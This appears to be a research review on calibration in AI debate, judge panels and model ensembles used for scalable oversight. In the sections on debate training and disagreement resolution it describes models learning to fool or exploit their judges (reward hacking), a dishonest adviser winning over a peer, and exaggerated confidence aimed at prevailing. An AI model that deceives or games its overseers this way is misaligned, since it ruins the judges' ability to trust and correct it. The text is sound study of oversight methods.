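A reward for influence can change a model's confidence through further training, or through selection if developers keep the models whose answers tend to prevail. It cannot do so during ordinary use, because the model's parameters stay fixed. However, a prompt that sets up a contest might also be enough to change it.

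Three experiments so far cover parts of this problem, but none tested whether a calibrated model stays calibrated once it is rewarded for winning, as it is when developers train debaters to persuade a judge. Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions it answered alone and combined its answers only afterwards. Prasad and Nguyen studied contests between models that had no special training in calibration. Zhu and colleagues came closest by training calibration within debates, but they did not reward models for persuading their peers.

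A result from Damani and colleagues suggests that even without such a reward, two copies of a model could defend contradictory answers with high confidence, as the debaters did. They added up their model's average confidence in each of the different answers it gave to the same question. The total should not exceed 100%, because only one answer can be right. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, although it was much closer to 100% than for the model trained only on right answers.

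If developers do reward prevailing, they can give the Brier term more weight. With weight k, the best report is p + λ/(2k), so at λ = 0.2 a weight of 5 would reduce the exaggeration from ten points to two. But the reward for a right answer has to grow as well. If it stayed at 1, the part of the reward that depends on accuracy would average p − 5p(1 − p) for an honest report, which is negative whenever p is below 80%. The model would then earn more from giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence close to 0% than from many honest attempts.

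Another option is to reward each member only when the group's final answer is right. Suppose two members with independent errors disagree, the group follows the more confident one, and the second member honestly reports confidence c. The first member benefits from prevailing only if its own chance of being right is higher than c, and reporting its true confidence makes it prevail in exactly those cases. If the second member instead adds ten points to every report, the first does best by adding ten points too. The group would still choose the better answer in most cases, but neither member's stated confidence would be calibrated.

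## Debates and panels of AI judges used for oversight

Judged debate is designed to reward each debater for winning. Debaters must defend their assigned side whatever they believe, so how confident a debater sounds doesn't indicate which side is right, and the judge must decide. Researchers study judged debate mainly as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people or models checking them.

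Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems as an oversight method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Their central claim is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Suppose a debater uses a ten-step calculation to argue that an unsafe drug order is safe. At least one step must be false, and the opponent only has to find it. The judge can then check that step alone, for example whether the patient's weight was really in kilograms.

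Debate works only if the judge recognizes the false step once someone points it out and gives that step more weight than the liar's persuasiveness. This is close to Laughlin's condition that group members who are wrong must know enough to recognize the right answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2018 paper asked "will humans understand the debates" and left the answer to experiments. A judge could fail because it cannot understand either side's reasoning or because the debate is too long to follow. A liar might also make an argument so tangled that no one can find the flaw. Prover-estimator debate, a later design, aims to reduce this risk.

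### Early experiments

Debate's early successes came from experiments in which the debaters could read something the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a hidden text. Human judges chose the correct answer up to 88% of the time, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments. But the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the text too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal infer that some of the benefit came from debaters finding the relevant passages for the judge.

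*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tested debates without hidden information and found that they did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly.

Debate is usually compared with a single adviser, which argues for an answer that is right half the time. A judge that believes the adviser equally often whether it is right or wrong will be right only half the time. The FAR.AI talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a gullible AI judge in earlier work that believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. For the follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the researchers trained a calibrated judge, and its accuracy still improved as the debaters became stronger.

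### People as judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) measured people's confidence as well as their accuracy. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite verdicts in 448 sessions, and one copy that argued for a randomly assigned verdict in another 448.

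| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Right after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Brier score after (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.335 |
| Brier score if every answer had carried the average accuracy as its confidence | 0.210 | 0.240 |

The last row, calculated from the accuracies, provides a baseline for the Brier scores. Judges who heard a debate would have scored better by reporting 70% confidence every time. Judges who heard a single adviser scored worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50%. In Murphy's decomposition, miscalibration raised both groups' Brier scores more than discrimination lowered them, by about 0.02 after a debate and 0.095 after a single adviser. Debate therefore made judges' confidence much less misleading, but they remained overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

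The single adviser did most harm when it argued against a judge who was right. When the judge started with the right answer and the adviser defended the wrong one, which happened in 140 sessions, only 49.3% of judges kept their answer. The adviser defended a false answer half the time, which many real advisers would not do, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of debate over ordinary advice. The advantage was clear only for people with mainstream views. Among skeptics, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

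*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics on which many people hold a false belief. Participants first answered a general question, such as whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total.

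| Who decided | Number | Right before | Right after | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| One person, after a single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Three people, majority vote after a debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Three people, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Of the 92 people who read a debate and answered alone, 19 switched to the right answer and four switched away from it, which is good evidence that the debates corrected mistakes. The evidence that people can judge such debates reliably is weaker, because 53 of the 92 answered correctly and coin tosses would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, and 58.4% of them were right, which was also not significantly above chance.

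Judges' average confidence was 67.9% after a debate, about ten points above their accuracy, and 73.4% after hearing from a single adviser, nearly 25 points above. Confidence was still somewhat informative. In a pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall. Of the 27.6% who reported at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right. This group was also overconfident, but a developer could reasonably give its verdicts more weight.

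Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy of any method for human judges, but the lead over a plain majority vote was small. The percentages correspond to 47 of 72 groups reaching the right answer, compared with 45 under majority vote, and the weighted vote was already two groups ahead before the debate. The groups also never met, because Carro and colleagues formed them afterwards from people who had read the same debate and answered separately.

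When people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, they became more confident but not more accurate. The share of members who were right went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not statistically significant.

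### Language models as judges

Language models already knew most of the facts, so Carro and colleagues gave some only the question and gave others the question plus an instruction to hold either the true or the false general belief, each for half of the judgments. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate, and an asterisk marks changes that were significant after correction.

| Judge | No belief assigned | True or false belief assigned |
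|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8%* |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5%* | 44.2% → 39.8% |

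Only three of the 16 changes were significant improvements, and two were significant declines. One likely reason is that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, as it did for people. The models with a false belief may have kept it partly because they were instructed to answer from that perspective, though they were also told to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

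The small models were also sensitive to which debater came first. With no assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 42.4% when it came second. Averaging over both orders removes this effect from the experiment, but it would still affect a system that runs each debate once.

Assigned beliefs strongly affected confidence. Among the Claude judges in panels, those assigned a true belief had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89 after the debate. Those assigned a false belief had an AUROC of 0.10 to 0.37, so they were usually surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones, as people are on misleading questions. Agreeing with the assigned belief raised confidence by 10.0 points, while being right raised it by only 3.5.

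AI judges can do better with other tasks and prompts. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human participants and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Every type of AI judge they tried also did better with debate than with a single adviser.

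Overconfidence is also common among AI judges outside debates. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from 2025 or earlier on 350 pairs of replies, each with one correct and one subtly wrong reply. When the models stated their confidence, their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B, which was right 77.4% of the time, to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo, which was right 20.3% of the time. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.39, and measuring its confidence by repeated prompting or token probabilities instead raised it to 0.47 and 0.45, respectively.

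An accuracy of 20% is strange for a choice between two replies, since guessing would give 50%. The scoring may have counted the judge's unusable answers as errors, which would also have inflated the ECE. Results for the better judges are easier to interpret. Their accuracy was well above chance but still lower than their confidence. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had 64.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.18.

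### Panels that vote and panels that talk

Several AI judges might do better than one unreliable judge, provided they don't share the same errors. Carro and colleagues built panels of three judges split 2–1 and seven judges split 4–3, with the majority holding either the true or the false belief. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. In the forced-consensus version, the copies had to agree on one answer after discussion.

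| Uniform panel of three | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Discussion, then separate answers | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion with forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

The gains from voting were not significant, but forced consensus significantly reduced accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022 after correction). Its final accuracy was also significantly lower than every other method's.

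However, panels that failed to agree counted as wrong. These made up 4.1% of the 386 panels, or about 16. Twenty-four panels went from right to wrong and five went the other way, for a net drop of 19. Up to 16 of the 24 may therefore have ended without a verdict instead of agreeing on a wrong one. For training, a missing verdict is much less harmful than a wrong one, because a developer can leave the case out or send it to a person.

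Panels of seven judges did not perform significantly better than panels of three under any method. Compared with a majority vote, weighting votes by confidence before the debate raised accuracy from 16.7% to 44.4% in panels of seven with four misinformed judges, but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.8% in panels with four well-informed judges. Overall, the weighted vote was right 63.1% of the time and the majority 52.5%, probably because the well-informed judges were slightly more confident. The debate did not increase this advantage, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two rules was significant.

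Judges in the minority were much more likely to change sides during discussions than judges in the majority. In uniform panels of three that did not have to agree, 25.1% of minority judges changed sides, compared with 8.2% of majority judges (p < 0.001). How often a minority judge changed sides also seemed to depend on whether it was right and who else was on the panel.

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
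|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, seven judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Mixed, three judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Mixed, seven judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The evidence that minorities with the right answer are weaker in uniform panels is only suggestive. In panels of three, even after the researchers controlled for how confident the two sides were, the difference was not significant once they corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.028 before correction, 0.22 after). The pattern differed significantly between uniform and mixed panels of seven judges (p < 0.001), but not of three (p = 0.21). So we can be fairly sure that composition mattered in the larger panels, but not that wrong answers are generally more persuasive in uniform ones.

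Confidence did not protect judges who were right but in the minority. In uniform panels of three, their confidence averaged 81.5, compared with 78.7 for minority judges who were wrong. After discussion, confidence in uniform panels no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.44 for three judges and 0.48 for seven. In mixed panels, the AUROC was 0.59 for three judges and 0.61 for seven.

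In mixed panels of seven judges, accuracy fell from 61.3% before the debate to 58.3% after it, and discussion then raised it to 64.3% (p = 0.006 for the increase). About half of the gain from discussion therefore only recovered the accuracy lost in the debate. The judges differed in both underlying model and demographic persona, so it is unclear which difference helped. The experiment also did not include a vote among mixed judges without discussion, which might have worked as well.

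### Advisers who try to agree

Jiang and colleagues tested a cooperative alternative to debate. They took 620 difficult exam questions on which two advisers disagreed and one was right. The advisers were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. In the debates, each adviser defended its first answer for five rounds. In the alternative, called disagreement resolution, each round went as follows:

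1. Each adviser read the other's answer and reasoning.
2. It listed every point of conflict and said which side had the stronger argument on each.
3. It kept its own answer or adopted the other's, and rated its confidence as low, medium or high.

The exchange ended when the advisers agreed or after five rounds. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gave the final answer.

| Method | Average share right |
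|---|---|
| Judge without advice | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both advisers argue separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

In each case, exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start, so choosing between their answers at random would have been right 50% of the time. Judges did no better than that with a debate. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, and the difference was significant in eight. But always following the stronger adviser would have done slightly better on average.

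That shortcut requires knowing which adviser is stronger. A second comparison used questions balanced so that each adviser was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations and was right 58.8% of the time on average, so the exchange helped in some way beyond deferring to the better model. The exception was on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4o and Claude did worse than chance under either method.

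The judge had almost no influence on these results. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. In effect, two models debated as peers and the judge formally approved the outcome. This setup suits a weak judge because it leaves the judge little to decide. With a stronger judge, its advantage over debate disappeared.

It also depends on honest advisers, which Jiang and colleagues assume. They argue, but did not test, that a dishonest model would be about equally dangerous in either arrangement. The dangers may well differ, because an honest opponent in a debate keeps objecting until the end, whereas in disagreement resolution a dishonest adviser who persuades the other adviser removes the only objection the judge would have heard.

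### A calibration bound that leaves out the truth

Jiang and colleagues also offer a proof that cooperation beats debate when the judge is weak and the advisers are "reasonably calibrated". Lemma 4, the step that involves calibration, is wrong as printed, and the mistake shows what such an argument requires.

Call the correct answer C and the wrong one W. Let p be an adviser's belief that C is correct, and let Z be 1 if the adviser chooses C and 0 if it chooses W. The adviser chooses C whenever p is at least 1/2. The calibration score is

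β = E[(Z − p)²]

and the lemma claims that

Pr(adviser chooses W) ≤ 4β

An adviser that is certain of the wrong answer on every question has a p of 0 and always chooses W, so its Z is also 0. Its β is therefore 0, a perfect score, and the lemma implies that it never errs, although it is wrong every time.

β compares the adviser's belief with the adviser's own choice rather than with the correct answer. A footnote correctly equates β with the Brier score for a binary event, but that event is the adviser's choice. The proof in the appendix has a related problem because it bounds the probability that the adviser chooses C with p below 1/2 or W with p at or above 1/2, and the adviser's decision rule already excludes both cases.

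The bound works if the score compares belief with the truth. Since C is correct by definition, the right score is

B = E[(1 − p)²]

When the adviser chooses W, p is below 1/2, so (1 − p)² is more than 1/4. The average B is therefore at least a quarter of the error rate, which gives Pr(adviser chooses W) ≤ 4B.

Even this version needs more than calibration. An adviser that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its B is 0.21, so the bound only guarantees an error rate below 84%. The proof adds the bounds for the two advisers to show that both end up right at least 1 − 8B of the time. This guarantee exceeds 50% only if B is below 1/16. To reach that, a calibrated adviser with constant confidence would need to be right more than 93% of the time on questions where the two advisers initially disagreed.

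Measuring B also requires an answer key, which could be used to count the errors directly. If each of the two advisers is wrong 7% of the time, both are right at least 86% of the time, a much stronger guarantee than the one based on B. A high confidence utility would make cooperation succeed, because the adviser who is right on a given question would be less willing to give way than the other.

Jiang and colleagues used a more sensible score in their experiments, comparing an adviser's confidence in its answer with whether that answer was right. They converted high, medium and low confidence to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Moves that ended on the right answer scored 0.07 to 0.14, while moves that ended on the wrong one scored 0.41 to 0.55. They conclude that advisers are better calibrated when they move toward the truth.

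But any adviser that usually reports high confidence would show this pattern. A high-confidence answer always scores 0.0625 if it is right and 0.5625 if it is wrong, and GLM-4.6's scores were close to both figures. If it used only the high and medium ratings, it reported high confidence more than 90% of the time whether it was right or wrong.

Averaged over all of an adviser's moves, the four models' scores range from 0.24 to 0.27, and always reporting 50% would score 0.25. Four times these averages is about 1, so even the corrected bound is not useful for these advisers. Their stated confidence was close to worthless, so their success came from the reasons they exchanged or from differences in ability.

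### Debate as a source of training rewards

Developers can train another model using an AI judge's verdicts as rewards, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The trained model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking. A judge that confidently approves wrong answers is especially harmful here because training teaches the model to keep giving them.

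*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests whether an opposing critic can prevent a model from learning to fool its judge. Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model quickly learned to fool the judge when there was no critic, but the judge stayed reliable throughout training when a critic argued against the model's answers. With the critic, the model also reached a higher peak accuracy, reported as recovering 45% of the performance gap, and kept the improvement over many further training steps.

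The researchers used mathematics because they could check the answers. In a summary under the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the method is meant for goals that are harder to verify, such as writing code that is easy to maintain and also passes its tests. However, without limits on the players, the critic may learn to fool the judge. Carro and colleagues describe a similar result by Wells and colleagues (2026), who found that training on debates made answers to mathematics problems more accurate but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

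Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic improves the judge's verdicts. One model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its answer and there was no critic. The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

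| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

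In the three successful pairings, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many right answers as before. Approving fewer wrong answers is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong answer rewards faulty reasoning.

In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two pairings, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked far less once there was a critic, treating the critic's opinion as testimony. These differences could plausibly explain the results, but the hypothesis needs more testing because there were only five pairings. The differences may also partly reflect the models' general ability.

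Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore ask for a single critique instead of a full debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking beforehand whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims.

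## What each kind of scheme needs from calibration

Even when every member's confidence is accurate, the group's confidence can be wrong. Suppose a hospital runs two copies of one reviewer model. Each copy reports 80% confidence in every verdict and is right 80% of the time, and the two always agree. Log-odds weighting multiplies their odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1, which gives the group 94% confidence. But the second copy adds no information, so the group is still right only 80% of the time.

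Recalibrating the copies would not help, because each is already calibrated. What the pair lacks is joint calibration, which means that the group's stated probability is right given all the members' answers and confidences together:

group confidence = Pr(group's answer is right | y₁, c₁, …, yₙ, cₙ)

If two reviewers with independent errors agree and each is 80% confident, the full 94% is justified. A formula that uses only the members' answers and confidences can't be right for both pairs, because the correct result also depends on how their errors are related.

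Averaging the confidences would give the two copies the right figure, but it makes groups with independent evidence underconfident. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) constructs ten calibrated members whose average is not calibrated. Each case has four possible answers, whose true probabilities vary from case to case. Each member pairs up the cases at random and gives both cases in a pair the average of their true probabilities. Because the ten members use different pairings, their average forecast for an answer is about halfway between its true probability and the overall mean of 25%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gets an average forecast of about 52.5%.

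### Which member to follow in a dispute

The most-confident rule needs less than joint calibration. It affects the decision only when members disagree, so its success depends on how often the most confident member is right in those cases. The drug reviewer that was right on 95% of its approvals but only half of the disputed ones would pass an ordinary calibration test but fail one limited to disagreements.

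For two members, simple counting gives a sufficient condition. Take all the cases in which A reports confidence a and B reports a lower confidence b, and suppose that on exactly these cases A is right a share a of the time and B a share b. Cases that both get right count equally toward both shares, so the difference between the shares comes from cases that only one gets right:

Pr(only A is right) − Pr(only B is right) = a − b

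The difference between A's accuracy, a, and B's accuracy, b, is positive, so when the two disagree, A, the more confident member, is more likely to be right than B, even if their errors are correlated. With two possible answers, if they disagree in a share D of cases, A is right in 1/2 + (a − b)/(2D) of the disagreements. If a is 95% and b is 60%, independent errors would make D 41%, and A would be right in 93% of the disagreements.

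Calibration over all of a member's cases does not ensure this. Suppose two reviewers check 100 drug orders for adults and 100 for children.

| Orders | A's confidence | A right | B's confidence | B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 80% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Children | 80% | 65% | 70% | 70% |

Both reviewers are calibrated, and each is right on 160 of the 200 orders. But the most-confident rule follows B on the adults' orders and A on the children's, so the pair is right only 77.5% of the time. Always following the less confident reviewer would give 82.5%. A's 80% confidence matches its accuracy across all the orders, but not its accuracy among orders where B reported the same confidence.

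### Correcting the group's confidence

One remedy is to leave the choice of answer alone and correct the group's confidence using past cases. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, did this for 30 pairs of open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read its partner's reasoning and answered again. Its second answer replaced the first only if its confidence had risen by more than a fitted threshold. The researchers calibrated each model's confidence and then combined the two log-odds, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, with a discount w:

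- if the models agree, group log-odds = w(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)
- if they disagree, group log-odds = w|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|, in favor of the more confident model

A w of 1 treats the models as independent, while 0.5 would be right for the two copies that always agree. The best-fitting w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. With w at 0.65, two models that are each 80% confident in the same answer have a group confidence of 86%.

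The discount roughly halved the pairs' ECE, from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It can't change which answer a pair chooses, because it shrinks both models' log-odds by the same factor. It corrects only for the average overlap between two models, so a pair will still be overconfident on questions where both models share a misconception.

A group that reports its share of votes as its confidence tends instead to be underconfident. If 70% of a very large crowd votes correctly on every question, the majority is always right, but the group reports only 70% confidence. Singer, Arab and colleagues prove in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) that, under fairly general conditions, a weighted vote share becomes calibrated as the crowd grows only if the weighted average accuracy approaches 100%.

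They also tested vote shares on 39 sets of human judgments, where the average ECE was 0.12 and the shares tended to be too low. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each person's error rates from the pattern of votes and then applies Bayes' rule, had an ECE of 0.14 and tended to be overconfident. A one-parameter correction lowered the ECE to 0.06 for Dawid-Skene but only to 0.11 for vote shares. Singer and colleagues prove that the Bayesian vote is perfectly calibrated when its model of the voters is correct, but that model assumes voters err independently once the right answer is fixed. The evidence on language models is weaker because it covers only two sets of questions, and the paper's text and table give different errors for what appears to be the same group of models.

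Communication can turn an underconfident vote share into an overconfident one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, found that vote shares were lower than accuracy when models answered school mathematics problems separately, but higher when models passed answers along a chain on questions about common misconceptions.

The correction compares the models' answers after communication with answers the same models gave separately. Across five benchmarks and five arrangements, the raw vote share had an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.73. Platt scaling lowered the ECE to 0.08 but could not improve the AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order. The correction achieved an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.84. It requires running the models twice, with and without communication, and training on questions with known answers. It also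 receives the name of the benchmark each question comes from, so these results do not show that it would work on an unfamiliar subject.

Calibrating the members still matters. In *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), combining several models' probabilities helped more than calibration, but the gain required calibration.

The theorem in Wang (2026), *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, does not show that calibrated members can produce a miscalibrated group. Wang assumes that the average of the members' forecasts is the true probability, and under that assumption a member's own forecast is generally not calibrated. Wang also measured correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the forecasts of classifiers trained separately on overlapping data. These correlations don't measure how often the classifiers share errors, because accurate forecasts also correlate strongly.

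### Calibration within many groups

In the example with adults and children, A would have been safe to follow if it had been calibrated for each kind of patient. Multicalibration requires calibration for every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. For example, a lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability might be calibrated for the community as a whole, but it would hurt the members who were likely to repay.

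A predictor is α-multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every probability v that it reports,

|v − average true probability among the cases in S that receive v| ≤ α

apart from a small share of exceptions. The groups must be ones that a program can recognize from the available data. For a drug reviewer, these data could include a colleague's verdict and confidence. "Orders to which a colleague objected with 60% confidence" would then be one of the groups, and the reviewer's confidence would have to be right there too, to within α.

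The multicalibration algorithm repeatedly looks for a group whose predictions are off and shifts them. This sacrifices little accuracy, since some multicalibrated predictor has an average squared error within 6α of that of the best predictor in any chosen comparison set. But the algorithm can require a lot of data. The proven bound on the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving α multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by nearly three.

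Running time is also an obstacle, because the general algorithm has to search through all the groups. Full joint calibration treats each combination of reports as a separate group, and five members, each with two possible answers and five confidence levels, can produce 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a much faster method for arbitrary collections of groups would also solve a learning problem that computer scientists believe to be hard.

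Multicalibration also guarantees calibration only on the groups of questions in its collection. If nothing in the data distinguishes misleading questions from ordinary ones, a multicalibrated group of agents can still be confidently wrong on the misleading ones.

### Calibration during a conversation

Members who talk can reach agreement with a much weaker guarantee. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Collina, Goel and colleagues consider a doctor and a model that see one patient each day. They take turns estimating the probability of some outcome until their estimates are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

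Conversation calibration requires each party's figure to be right on average, given that figure and the other party's previous figure. For example, on days when the model says 90% just after the doctor has said 60%, the outcome must occur 90% of the time. This must hold for every pair of figures in every round, but it need not hold for every possible history of the conversation.

The proof that they will agree works by tracking squared error. On the days in the example, the doctor's 60% has an average squared error of 0.18 and the model's 90% has 0.09. The difference is the square of the gap between the two figures, 0.3². So whenever a calibrated reply differs from the previous figure by at least ε, the expected squared error falls by at least ε². If a share δ of days is still unsettled, the average over all days falls by at least ε²δ per round. Since the error starts at no more than 1 and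 cannot fall below 0, the parties must agree on all but a share δ of days within

1 / (ε²δ) rounds

With ε and δ both at 0.1, this upper limit is 1,000 rounds. If the parties exchange recommended actions, such as approving or stopping an order, a similar condition lowers the limit to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. In both cases, they end up with better predictions or decisions than either made at the start.

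For larger groups, it is enough for one member to be calibrated with respect to each of the others, and each of them with respect to that member. This avoids the 100,000 combinations in the previous example. Collina and colleagues also give an algorithm that turns any predictive model into a conversation-calibrated one, but the algorithm must receive the outcome after each conversation. They suggest adapting their framework to debates between language models but did not test it on any.

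Members can also agree without using everything they know. Suppose two members each see one of two coin tosses and must estimate the chance that the tosses match. Both say 50% and agree at once, even though together they know the answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) replaces conversation calibration with a stronger condition, conversation swap regret, to make better use of the members' combined information.

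### Probabilities an opponent can't fault

In judged debate, a calibrated estimate can help against an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but finding its factors would take far too long. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which, so an honest opponent who has to identify a false one will usually lose.

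Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including the probability that several are true together.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
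4. The prover breaks that subclaim down further, and the process repeats until a human can judge what is left.

The prover earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, the estimator can assign a 90% probability to each range being empty and a near-zero probability to all ten being empty. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't expect to gain by challenging any of these estimates.

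The estimator's probabilities therefore only have to be indistinguishable from the truth, on average, by any test the prover could carry out, even if they are wrong in individual cases. This resembles multicalibration, with the prover's abilities determining which errors matter.

An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, but an honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. A proof that fails if any of its 100 steps fails has a ρ of 100. The protocol may reject a correct argument that is too unstable, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

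The guarantee has other limitations. The bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, and going from five to ten multiplies it by about 65,000. The proof constructs a good estimator using the right answers, so it shows that one exists but not that ordinary training would find it. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

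### Requirements for each arrangement

What an ensemble needs from calibration depends on its voting rule. Choosing the most confident member's answer requires each member to be calibrated given the other members' confidence as well as its own. Log-odds weighting also needs a correction for shared errors, which the members cannot supply because none of them has information about how its errors relate to the others'.

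Peer debate needs calibration at two points. During the discussion, a member should adopt a peer's answer only if it is more likely to be right than its own, given both members' confidence and the peer's reasons. After the discussion, the aggregator should give agreement less weight than it would if the members had answered separately. Agents that work in sequence also need calibration. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that the next agent uses the reported confidence automatically, so a miscalibrated figure can bias everything that follows.

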